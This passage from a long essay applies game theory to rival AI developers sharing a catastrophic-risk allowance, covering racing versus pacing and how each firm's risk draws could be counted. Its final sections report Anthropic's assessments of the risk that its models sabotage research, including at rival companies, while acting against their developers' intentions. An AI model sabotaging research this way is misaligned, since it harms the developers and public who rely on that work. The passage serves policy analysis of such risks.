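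The slowdown from one developer stopping depends heavily on which one stops. In the table of unequal developers, total use falls from 31.3% to 17.0% a year if A, the least patient, stops, but only to 30.8% if E does. A patient developer gives up less near-term use by stopping, so E is probably more likely than A to volunteer, even though that would barely reduce the total.

How the others react when one developer stops also depends on η, and they slow down only where depletion is fastest. In the continuous version with ρ = 5%, going from five developers to four reduces the total rate from 4.2% to 4.0% a year at η = 2, because the remaining four speed up and replace nearly all of the leaver's use. At η = 1 the rate falls from 25% to 20%. At η = 0.9 it falls from 50% to 33%, more than the leaver's own 10 points, because the others have less reason to hurry and also slow down. At η = 0.8, five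 developers have no steady equilibrium but four do, although they still use up the limit at a rate of 100% a year.

All of this assumes that an unused allowance is valuable only as a source of later draws. *A dynamic common property resource problem with amenity value and extraction costs* (Sorger, 2005) drops that assumption and studies a restriction on one player's extraction. In its model, extraction is costly and players also benefit from the stock itself, as people benefit from a standing forest. For AI, the benefit would be the lower chance of catastrophe from leaving some of the allowance unused. Developers who valued that would have some reason not to use up everything a rival had saved.

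### Better safety methods

A safety technique that halves the risk of every system makes nobody safer if every developer can use it, at least while the shared limit holds. Developers use the same amounts of risk in the same years as before and build systems that are twice as capable, because each unit of risk now allows twice as much capability. At every η other than 1, that doubling multiplies all payoffs by the same number, so, as with the logarithm, no developer has a reason to change its rule.

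Steady progress is different, because it changes what a unit of risk will be worth later. If the capability that a unit buys grows at the rate g, developers behave as if their discount rate were ρ − g(1 − η). With g = 10% and η = 0.9, five rivals use 40% of the remaining limit a year instead of 50%, since some of them find it worth waiting for better methods. With η = 2 the effect reverses, and their use rises from 4.2% to 12.5%, because they expect later systems to achieve much with very little risk and so see less need to save any of the limit. The planner's use also rises, from 2.5% to 7.5%, so the faster use at η = 2 is not in itself a result of rivalry.

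Better methods could make things worse if they set off a scramble. *The Voracity Effect* (Tornell and Lane, 1999) analyses a country with weak institutions in which several powerful groups can all use the budget to take the nation's capital for themselves. When a windfall arrives, for example from higher export prices, the groups increase what they take by more than the windfall, and economic growth slows.

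Measured by the capability it permits, the allowance grows at the rate g when safety progress is steady, as capital does when it earns a return. A voracity effect would mean that raising g by one point raises total use by more than one point. This never happens in the fish war model. At η = 2, five rivals raise their total use by 0.83 points for each additional point of g, and below η = 1 they reduce it.

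The result changes if developers can move their gains out of each other's reach. A company can invest the revenue from a risky system, and rivals can't draw on that money. Suppose profits are proportional to the capability a developer builds, and invested profits earn β a year. A developer then compares β with the return on leaving the allowance alone, which is g less the part that its rivals draw, (n − 1)s. If each developer is to be willing to draw at a steady rate, the two must be equal, so

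$$s = \frac{g-\beta}{n-1}.$$

With five developers, β = 5% and g = 10%, total use is 6.25% of the remaining allowance a year. If faster safety research raises g to 14%, total use rises to 11.25%. Because of this voracity effect, in which a four-point rise in g raises use by five points, the capability that the remaining allowance permits grows by 2.75% a year instead of 3.75%.

The equilibrium is fragile because it needs every developer to draw on the allowance at exactly the rate that leaves the others indifferent. Racing at full speed is also an equilibrium, and it is the likely one if g is below β, since invested profit then grows faster than an untouched allowance. Whether the voracity effect threatens a real risk limit therefore depends on how easily developers can turn risk into profit and invest it. This seems fairly easy for commercial companies and much harder for a state project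 pursuing military advantage.

Lane and Tornell also found that economies grow faster when power is spread among more groups, whereas in the fish war more rivals use up a stock faster. Their result follows from the formula, in which total use rises by n/(n − 1) points for each point of g. That is two points with two developers and 1.25 with five. When there are many groups, each needs to take only a little more to make the others indifferent again.

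### When rivals do not use too much

Each result so far depends on particular assumptions, and economists have found games in which rivals use a common stock at the right speed or even too slowly. In *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, Dutta and Sundaram (1993) studied the same kind of game as Levhari and Mirman. They also assumed that players look only at the current stock, but they allowed harvesting rules of any shape and gave an example in which rivals harvest less than a planner would. The rivals are still worse off than under the planner, because using too little also wastes the stock's potential.

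A rule that jumps at some level of the stock can deter overuse even though it ignores past behavior. Users might take modest amounts while the stock is above that level and as much as they can once it falls below, which gives each of them a reason not to push it below. Jaakkola and Wagener (2020) worked out all the symmetric equilibria with memoryless rules for a model of climate change. Only one of them uses a rule without jumps, and every player prefers any of the others to it. The fixed fractions in the fish war are rules without jumps, so the figure of 20.8% a year for five developers may well be among the more pessimistic possibilities.

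Developers can't under-use a risk allowance as much as fishers can under-use a fish stock. To leave part of the allowance permanently unused, they would eventually have to cut their draws to almost nothing. Any developer would then gain by taking the remainder, because its rivals would have nothing left to withhold from it. Jumps in the rules could still slow the draws but could not preserve part of the allowance.

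*Existence and properties of equilibria for a dynamic game on productive assets* (Dockner and Sorger, 1996) changes a different assumption, the growth of the stock. For two agents who share a productive asset, it constructs infinitely many equilibria in which each agent's use depends only on the current stock, and all of them lead to overconsumption. Another 1996 paper, by Sorger alone, extends this to more players. It shows that if the initial stock is large enough, some of the equilibria keep the stock very close to the planner's long-run level for an arbitrarily long time before it falls. So the model alone can't be used to predict when the overuse will come. Sorger's proof requires that the stock, when small, grow faster than the discount rate times the number of players. For five developers with a discount rate of 5%, that is over 25% a year, whereas the allowance does not grow.

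The speed of depletion also depends on the cost of using the stock. *Harvesting the Commons* (Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, 2018) found that if users are few relative to the cost of harvesting, they harvest an unmanaged commons at exactly the best rate, because they want so little that the resource isn't scarce. It also warns that a fall in harvesting costs can ruin such a commons. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a time when dangerous systems are so expensive to build that no developer's draw on the shared limit matters much to the others. Cheaper computing would end that period, and so would the gradual accumulation of small draws.

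Players may also value the stock itself. Akao and Sorger (2012) proved in *On the sustainability of a common property resource* that almost any path of resource use, ruinous or sustainable, is then an equilibrium of some game. This means overuse is not inevitable in such games, but the result is a weak guide to what AI developers will do, because Akao and Sorger construct both the payoffs and the behaviour of the resource to fit the chosen path. One of their examples needs a discount factor of about 0.01, which means players give next year almost no weight.

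A disaster that hurts the users gives them a more practical reason for restraint. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, considered a resource that refills completely every year unless its users together take more than a threshold amount, which destroys it permanently. An example is a freshwater reservoir that seawater will spoil if the water table falls too low. When everybody knows the threshold, staying at it can be an equilibrium, because a user who crosses it gains once but loses the resource in every later year.

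Staying at the threshold is worthwhile only if it allows enough use each year. Suppose five users have a discount factor of 0.8 and payoffs equal to the square root of what they use. Staying is best for the group if the threshold lets them use at least 4% of the resource each year in total. Five users acting as rivals can keep to it only if it allows at least 17%, and ten rivals need 29%. Immediate depletion is always an equilibrium too, because a user who expects the others to cross the threshold does best to take as much as it can.

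Diekert finds that if nobody knows where the threshold lies, users who coordinate on caution increase their use at most once. If that doesn't trigger the disaster, they stay at the new level for good, because they know it is safe but not how much closer they are to the threshold, and they now have more to lose from another increase. Five cautious rivals with the same payoffs, who think every level equally likely to be the threshold, stop experimenting once they know that 53% of the resource is safe to use. A single owner would stop at 38%.

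Diekert also applies the threat to a stock that doesn't regrow, using the example of a mine whose shafts collapse if its owners extract too much in one year. The AI counterpart would be a combined draw so large that it caused a public disaster and led governments to end all further development. In the model, the threat limits draws in the early years, when rivals would otherwise take the most. Once the stock is so small that they would stay below the threshold anyway, they return to ordinary rivalry.

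The threat of losing everything could greatly slow the use of the allowance. Suppose five developers with logarithmic payoffs and δ = 0.95 know that they will lose everything if together they use more than 5% of the original allowance in any one year. If they coordinate to stay within that limit, they use 5% a year for sixteen years. After ten years they have used half of the allowance, compared with 90% without the threat and 40% on the planner's path. Logarithmic payoffs exaggerate the developers' caution in this example, just as they exaggerate how bad a complete pause would be.

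People may fail to coordinate even when caution is better for all of them. Diekert describes a 2013 laboratory study by Bochet and colleagues of a related one-shot game, in which players shared a resource with an uncertain limit. The game had both a cautious and a dangerous equilibrium, and the participants did not settle on the cautious one. Diekert could not tell from the paper whether they were able to talk to each other, which has been crucial to cooperation in other threshold experiments.

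## When rivals also gain from being ahead and no limit is enforced

The calculations so far assume that developers must stop once the allowance is gone. None of the laws and company policies described at the start imposes such a stop, so a developer that releases a dangerous system does not reduce the risk its rivals are allowed to take. A large enough catastrophe would still put all the developers out of business, whoever caused it. Each developer then limits its risk only as far as the danger to itself makes that worthwhile.

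### One developer's loss and everyone's loss

Let W be the value of the profits that a developer expects to earn in future if no catastrophe happens, and let b(d) be what it earns from a draw of d. A little more risk brings in extra profit of b′(d) but puts W at stake, and the developer keeps adding risk until the two balance. The planner makes the same calculation for all n developers, each of which would lose W:

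$$\text{developer: } b'(d) = W \qquad\qquad \text{planner: } b'(d) = nW$$

With logarithmic payoffs, as in the fish war, b′(d) equals k/d for some constant k. Each developer draws k/W and the planner would allow it k/(nW), so five rivals take five times as much risk as the planner would allow. That is close to the fourfold excess in the first year of the fish war, but those rivals slowed as the fixed total shrank, and without a limit nothing makes developers slow down. If the planner's path carried a risk of 0.2% a year, five rivals would run about 1% a year, and the chance of a catastrophe over fifty years would be about 39% instead of just under 10%.

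One developer's restraint does more good without an enforced limit than it did under a fixed one. When developer A halved its draw on the limit in the earlier example, the other four used up what it had saved. Without a limit, A's restraint leaves nothing for the others to use up, so a risk that A declines to take never arises. This holds as long as its rivals' profits do not depend on what A does.

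The loss W also shrinks when rivals take more risk. Suppose a developer earns $25 billion a year and discounts the future at 5%, so that W is 25/0.05, or $500 billion. If its rivals create a 5% chance of catastrophe every year, W falls to 25/(0.05 + 0.05), or $250 billion. The developer now has half as much to lose, so it will accept risks that it would have refused in a safer industry.

The analysis so far leaves out the customers a developer can win from its rivals by being ahead. The next table uses invented numbers for Developer A, one of five developers that each have $500 billion of future profits at stake. Developer A is considering a system that would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

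| Billions of dollars | Developer A | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| New profit that the system creates | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Profit that A takes from its rivals | +0.4 | 0 |
| Expected loss from the added risk | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | +0.1 | −2.3 |

A releases the system. Its own expected loss would have stopped it if the system had only created new profit, but the customers it wins from rivals tip the balance. For the planner those customers merely move from one developer to another. (A planner who also counted the harm to the public would enter a far larger loss in the third row.)

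### A contest that the least restricted developer decides

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies a case where the only gain is the one in the second row of that table. Several players develop the same technology, and each decides how much to restrict it. A less restricted technology is stronger and more likely to win a prize of fixed size. If restrictions fall below some threshold, the technology destroys everybody, but nobody knows the threshold in advance. Whether the players cross it depends only on the player with the fewest restrictions.

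In every equilibrium in which players do not choose at random, they all choose the same level of strictness. Suppose A is stricter than B. B's technology already sets the risk, so A can loosen its own to B's level and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger. This holds even if A fears a catastrophe far more than B does. The player who values winning most determines how loose the common level can be, and the more cautious players match it. Anthropic describes much the same situation when it says that if others paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

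The keenest player still has a reason to stop somewhere. Loosening its restrictions beyond the common level raises its chance of winning, but it now sets the risk for everyone, itself included. It compares the gain with the added chance of catastrophe multiplied by its own loss, just as in the developer's condition above. Polborn works out the result for the case where the risk rises in proportion to looseness. If n players are alike, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

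$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{n\,(n+w)}{(n-1)\,m\,w}}.$$

Here w is the value of winning, measured against a loss of 1 from catastrophe, and m measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. In a contest between two players, one whose technology is 10% stronger wins 57% of the time at m = 3 and 95% of the time at m = 30. With w = 0.1, so that each player regards a catastrophe as ten times as bad as winning is good, the probabilities come out like this:

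| Players | Catastrophe, m = 3 | Catastrophe, m = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A planner would accept no risk, because the prize is the same size whoever wins it and the players gain nothing as a group by loosening their restrictions together. All the risk in the table therefore comes from rivalry. Two players at m = 30 have an expected payoff of about −0.39, so each would much rather have given up the prize and lived in safety. The table shows the safest equilibria. Everyone dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium too, because a player gains no safety by keeping some if the others have none.

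Polborn illustrates the attitudes behind w with the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 Compton heard that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. He later wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of that, which corresponds to w = 0. But he ended up accepting a small chance, and reportedly set the limit at about three in a million. The calculations came out slightly below that limit, and the project went on.

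The players in this contest choose once, at the same time, so none can hold back for a while to see whether the others follow. Proposals for pacing depend on that being possible.

### Two firms that race or pace

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each change their speed of development at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and each sees what the other has built. Safety advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, which the firms cannot influence. Racing means moving at speed 1, and pacing means moving at speed g, which keeps capability level with safety.

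The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety. If it is not ahead, a disaster is impossible. Once it is ahead, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate (the hazard) that stays the same or rises as the gap grows. The weaker firm adds nothing to the danger, however fast it moves, so two equally capable firms are exactly as dangerous as one firm alone at that level.

Until a disaster ends both firms' profits, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns

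$$e^{\alpha A_1 - \beta A_2}$$

per unit of time, where α is greater than β. (These two letters have new meanings here, unrelated to the growth of fish or the return on invested profits.) A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. If both move ahead together, both profits grow at the rate α − β.

Profits grow at α − β if both firms race and at g(α − β) if both pace, so racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate, but it also exposes the firms to the hazard. Because the hazard may rise over time, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as the effective hazard λ. This is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the actual, changing hazard does, starting from the point where capability and safety are level. Both firms are better off pacing if λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β).

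Below that value, nothing a rival does can make a firm pace. A firm that always races has the highest possible capability at every date, so its own capability determines the danger, and a slower rival only increases its profit. Racing therefore guarantees it at least the payoff it would get if both firms raced, and it races whenever that is more than it would get by pacing.

A second cutoff decides whether racing can still be an equilibrium when danger is higher. Consider a leader whose rival races whatever happens. If the leader paces for a while, it avoids the hazard λ and gives up growth of (1 − g)α. The rival moves at full speed in either case, so β plays no part in the comparison. When λ exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader does better by slowing down, and the rule "always race" is no longer an equilibrium. The two cutoffs divide the possible outcomes:

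- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not;
- if λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria;
- if λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

(Only the two patterns of behaviour that Fudenberg and Koh define enter this comparison. Other equilibria may exist beside them.)

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1. The next table gives the value of each outcome per unit of a firm's current profit, using a discount rate of 3 from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. Joint pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4, and joint racing is worth 1/(2 + λ).

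| Effective hazard λ | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | pacing |

In the middle row, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down while the other keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with these numbers in which the leader starts level with safety and has a lead of 0.1. If the leader paces, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time and the race resumes. The leader's payoff is then 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start, because the short period of safety doesn't make up for the lost lead.

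The unit of time in the model is arbitrary, so the same numbers can stand for many real situations. If one unit is twenty years, they describe firms that discount at 15% a year. Each firm's profits grow by 10% a year from its own work at full speed and shrink by 5% a year because of its rival's. The cutoffs are then hazards of 2.5% and 5% a year. Even the lower one would use up the 1% lifetime allowance from earlier examples in less than five months. At 4.5% a year, where racing is still an equilibrium, two firms that race have a 36% chance of a disaster within ten years.

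Both cutoffs rise in proportion to the value of speed. If full speed raised a firm's profits by 50% a year and lowered its rival's by 25%, the cutoffs would be 12.5% and 25% a year. Profits on that scale also make one of the model's assumptions harder to satisfy, that the discount rate exceeds α − β. Without it, firms that raced forever without a disaster would have infinitely valuable futures.

The range in which both outcomes are possible is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because one firm's progress harms the other. If β were zero, the firms would stop racing at the same hazard at which joint pacing became better for both. If β is above zero, they can keep racing past that point, though both would do better by pacing jointly.

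Faster safety research narrows the range and lowers both cutoffs, whereas in the fish war with logarithmic payoffs, progress in safety left every developer's behaviour unchanged. At g = 0.9 the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that pace can move almost as fast as firms that race and so give up little. Faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms pull away from safety more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect outweighs the second in the choice between racing and pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

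More patient firms are also more willing to pace if the hazard keeps rising during a race, because the worst danger is still to come. Patience does not have this effect if the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as capability passes safety.

Whether firms pace depends on where they start. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and a leader that is close enough to safety holds back until the follower catches up. Tied firms that are a little ahead of safety wait for it to catch up. If they are too far ahead, they race on, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and the danger would continue during the wait. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, tied firms wait only if they are less than 0.062 units ahead of safety. On the twenty-year scale, they reach that distance after about two and a half years of racing. Developers may therefore agree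 that pacing would have been better but already be too far ahead of safety to start.

The two cutoffs come from a considerably simplified model in which two firms see each other's work and cannot add to safety research. Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption that the firms see each other's work when they study how hidden progress and the threat of renewed racing affect pacing.

### When the shared loss drops out

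In the model of two firms, enough danger always ends the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion for two players who compete to be first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do all the cognitive work that people do. The first to deploy takes the whole value V if the system turns out to be safe, which happens with probability p. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player C. Deployment itself costs K. The two options are therefore worth

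$$\text{deploy first: } pV-(1-p)C-K \qquad\qquad \text{let the rival deploy first: } -(1-p)C.$$

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − p)C, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than K/p, no matter how large C is.

Tan compares this threshold with two others. A player with no rival would also count its own expected loss, and would deploy only if V > (K + (1 − p)C)/p. The planner counts the loss to both players and waits until V > (K + 2(1 − p)C)/p. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p = 0.9, K is $90 billion and C is $9 trillion. The rivals deploy once the system is worth $100 billion, while the lone player would wait for $1.1 trillion and the planner for $2.1 trillion. Tan calls the range between the rivals' threshold and the lone player's the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they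 expect to lose by doing so. If C doubles, the rivals still deploy at $100 billion, but the lone player's threshold rises to $2.1 trillion and the planner's to $4.1 trillion, so the suicide region widens.

The algebra is correct, so the disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh must come from the assumptions. In Tan's comparison, if a player does not deploy now, its rival does, with a system that is just as likely to fail. Tan explicitly assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default and cannot be deterred. Waiting therefore has no effect on the danger. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to race before a race has started. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first.

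To see how much depends on the default, suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q if developer A waits, and that otherwise neither deploys and both get nothing. Waiting is then worth −q(1 − p)C, and A deploys only if

$$V > \frac{K+(1-q)(1-p)\,C}{p}.$$

At q = 1 this is Tan's result, and at q = 0 it is the threshold for a player without rivals. With the numbers from before:

| Chance that the rival deploys if A waits | A deploys if the system is worth more than | The same if C doubles |
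|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 90% | $200 billion | $300 billion |
| 50% | $600 billion | $1,100 billion |
| 0% | $1,100 billion | $2,100 billion |

The loss drops out of A's decision only if A is certain that its rival will go ahead. A one-in-ten chance that the rival would hold back doubles the value at which A deploys, and greater danger then slows the race. Tan's conclusion is therefore an extreme case, although A's behaviour comes close to it whenever A is nearly sure that its rival will go ahead.

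The model of racing and pacing contains the same extreme case. If two firms are exactly level and one races no matter what, the other gains nothing by slowing down, because its rival's speed now determines the danger. Its best choice is to race however high the hazard, as in Tan's game. If one firm is ahead, however, the danger depends on that firm's own speed while its lead lasts. If the hazard is high enough, the leader does better to slow down even if its rival never will. A much lower hazard is enough if the rival responds to restraint with restraint.

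The two papers differ over whether a developer's restraint makes anyone safer. Restraint helps if the developer has a clear lead or if its rivals would respond, but it hardly helps if several developers are about to release equally dangerous systems and each expects the others to go ahead. Developers are probably in each position at different times, and they often won't know which. A lead shrinks while the leader waits, so a developer that means to slow down has to do it while it is still ahead.

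Some shared dangers still deter whoever would move first. Tan points out that in a nuclear standoff, a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the harm of war counts fully against striking. Biological weapons are closer to a private danger. *Information Hazards in AI Races* discusses an argument that states have rarely used them partly because they have a relatively high chance of infecting the user. An AI accident that ruined only the company responsible would similarly deter it, but one that hit every company equally would not deter a developer that was sure its rivals would go ahead.

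Beliefs about who is more careful can turn danger into a reason to hurry. Suppose A thinks that its own system is safe with probability p and its rival's with the lower probability p′. Letting the rival go first now costs A (1 − p′)C, which is more than it would risk by deploying itself, and its threshold falls to

$$\frac{K-(p-p')\,C}{p}.$$

In the example, a difference of one percentage point is enough to reduce the threshold to zero. A would deploy a system worth nothing to it just to keep the rival's off the market, and the larger the catastrophe it feared, the more eager it would be. Each player can believe that the other's system is the more dangerous one, although at most one of them can be right. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of several company heads, including Elon Musk, who has presented xAI as a corrective to its competitors.

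Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would be as large as before. That follows only if rivals are certain to go ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster could raise firms' estimate of the hazard above a cutoff, which would make pacing possible or end the race. Anthropic's pause in releasing advanced models is hard to explain if nobody gains by waiting. The pause fits a model in which a leader slows down, but it could also reflect concern about harm to the public, which neither model includes.

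### More firms, and racing for something worth less than nothing

Rivals' expected behaviour matters even more when there are more than two developers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work lowers the risk that AGI proves disastrous but delays its arrival.

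They first ask what happens if the industry's total resources stay the same and more firms share them. Each firm then devotes a larger part of its resources to speed. The industry moves faster and spends less on safety, and the risk of disaster when AGI arrives goes up.

As the number of firms grows, the risk can become so high that AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that success is worth 1 to the winner and that a disaster costs every firm 4. The winner's expected value is positive as long as the risk of disaster is below 20%. At a risk of 10%, it is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If more firms enter and push the risk to 25%, it falls to 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI.

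The firms keep racing past that point. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. In the example, a firm that leaves the race to an equally risky rival can expect −1, while a firm that stays can expect −0.25. The difference of 0.75 is the chance of success multiplied by the prize, because the expected loss is the same either way and cancels out, as it does in Tan's comparison.

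More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the same critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, additional resources may make development safer when there are few firms, because each can then put more into safety as well as capability. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a small industry and lower it in a crowded one.

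If one firm in this model can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors have less reason to hurry and slow down too, which may leave all of them better off. In the fish war, by contrast, rivals use up part of whatever another saves. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that executives who call for regulation while spending billions on the race need not be acting out of concern for the public, since a rule that binds every firm relieves each one of the pressure to neglect safety.

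The result on the number of firms contradicts Polborn's earlier contest model, in which two players are the worst case and each additional player makes the outcome safer. In that model, a player with nine rivals instead of one is less likely to overtake them all by slightly loosening its restrictions, so it gains less from doing so, but it would lose about as much in a catastrophe. Polborn's result holds only if no player values winning more than avoiding catastrophe. If one does, three players can be worse than two.

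Timing doesn't matter in the contest, and restrictions take no time or money. In the race for AGI, safety work uses resources that a firm could spend on speed, and the firm that finishes second may get little. Each additional rival then plausibly makes delay more dangerous for the others, because some firm is more likely to reach AGI while they wait. Whether the contest or the race is the better model depends on how much the first developer gains over the second. Another competitor may do less harm than the race implies if companies keep selling similar systems side by side, but may do a great deal if one breakthrough decides the outcome.

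## Measuring how much risk each developer has used

Any arrangement to slow developers down requires someone to track how much of the risk allowance each has used. That amount can only be estimated, unlike a fishing boat's catch, which can be measured.

### What goes into an entry

An entry would list a developer, a period, an activity (such as training, internal use or release), a threat and a probability. The probability is the hardest part to determine, and Anthropic gave one way to estimate it in its second Risk Report, published in August 2026, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company breaks down the risk from AI systems that act against their developer's intentions into three factors: the probability that such behaviour occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. If the allowance has a fixed definition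 of catastrophe, the second factor becomes the probability that the behaviour would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it.

Suppose experts can estimate each probability only to within a factor of ten. They put the chance of the behaviour at 1% to 10%, the chance that it would lead to catastrophe at 1% to 10%, and the chance that safeguards fail at 10% to 100%. The product then lies between 0.001% and 1%, so this one system may have used anywhere from a thousandth of a 1% allowance to all of it.

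The account needs a single number from that range. The geometric midpoint is about 0.03%, but the total probability is the average over all possible values, which the few high ones dominate. If the logarithm of the true figure follows a bell curve, with a 90% chance of lying inside the range, the average is 0.29%. Five developers entering the midpoint would together record 0.16 percentage points, while five entering the average would record 1.43 points and exceed the limit. A developer could therefore cut its recorded draw to a ninth by entering the midpoint instead of the average, without making a false statement. Using the average also gives developers a reason to measure risk well. If further research narrowed the range to between 0.01% and 0.1%, the midpoint would stay the same, but the average would fall to 0.04%.

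Timing is another difficulty, because a model adds risk for as long as people use it. Suppose a model adds 0.02 points a year. If it runs only on the company's own computers and the company retires it after two years, the account should show 0.04 points in the end. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them, so on the day of release the account has to include the risk from all later years. Ten years at the same rate come to 0.20 points, but the rate is a guess, because outsiders may strip out the safeguards or connect the model to better tools, while defences against misuse may also improve. The same applies if someone steals the weights.

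It can also be unclear which developer a draw should be attributed to. In its first *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expects other frontier developers to use its model Claude Opus 4.6, and it assesses the risk that the model sabotages research inside those companies. If Claude corrupted a rival's safety research and the rival's own model later caused a disaster, either company could reasonably argue that the draw should be attributed to the other. Anthropic is most concerned about sabotage that would raise the likelihood of some other catastrophe by half or more. Such sabotage would multiply other draws, so an account that only adds draws together can't represent it.

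### Overlapping risks and what rivals already do

Two developers' risks overlap when the same harm could happen through either of them. Suppose a group of would-be attackers needs help from a capable model. If one such model is available, the chance that they cause a catastrophe this year is 0.20% (all numbers here are invented). Each further model adds only 0.01 percentage points, because the attackers already have most of the help they need. Five developers, A to E, release equivalent models, so the true risk is 0.24%.

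One way to measure how much risk A has used is to compare a world that has only A's model with a world that has none. This gives 0.20 percentage points for A and for each of the others. Another way is to compare the world as it is with the same world minus A's model. Because the other four models would still be there, the risk would fall only from 0.24% to 0.23%, so by this measure A has used 0.01 percentage points.

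| How the account records a draw | Each developer's draw (points) | Total recorded | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk added by this model alone | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Risk added given what rivals already do | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Risk added in order of release | 0.20 for the first, 0.01 for each later one | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Average over every possible order of release | 0.048 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

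Counting each model's risk as if it were the only model released would use up a 1% allowance in a year, although the developers would really have used a quarter of it. Counting only the risk each model adds to that of its rivals' models is worse for the public. All five developers would truthfully report almost nothing, and the recorded total would take twenty years to reach 1%, by which time the real chance of a catastrophe would have been about 4.7%. Developer A's recorded use would also depend on its rivals' releases, which it doesn't control. It would be 0.20 percentage points if A were alone in the market, but 0.01 if four others released the same thing.

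Comparing with rivals is right when A decides whether to withdraw its model, because withdrawing alone would make the world only 0.01 points safer. But an account that used this number would leave out 0.19 points of risk that still exist. The reasoning behind the comparison also led each player in Tan's model to ignore the shared loss.

Assigning risk by order of release gives shares that add up to the correct total, but it puts nearly all of the risk on whoever came first. Averaging each developer's share over all possible orders gives what game theorists call the Shapley value, which also adds up to the correct total and gives equal developers equal shares. It requires a risk estimate for every combination of developers, which means 31 estimates for five developers. All four methods give practically the same result when the risks don't overlap, for example when each developer's systems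 might sabotage that developer's own safety work and the five chances are independent.

In its first Risk Report, Anthropic assesses both the "marginal" risk, which its systems add to the risks from other developers, and the "absolute" risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like its own. The marginal risk corresponds to the second row of the table. In the example, each of the five companies would report the same absolute risk of 0.24%, so adding up their reports would count the industry's risk five times. If the companies differ, each absolute figure describes an imaginary industry made up of copies of one company, and may not match the real total.

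### Estimates that companies and outsiders have published

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". They wrote it as practice for Anthropic's regular risk reports. In the summary of the first regular report, from February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage by AI systems and from help with known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic had said in its policy that these reports would quantify risk, but the summary contains no probabilities.

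Ratings like "very low" can't be added up. If "very low" means 0.001 percentage points, five developers with that rating have used 1/200 of a 1% limit, but if it means 0.1 percentage points, they have used half. Anthropic also doesn't compare its ratings with a limit. It argues that the risks are low and that its work passes a cost-benefit test for society, because a company at the frontier can do useful things.

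In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic's own argument still led to "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. A risk account that used averages would also rise, since a wider range raises the average even if the median stays the same. But when the rating is a word, outsiders can't tell whether the company's estimate rose or it became less confident.

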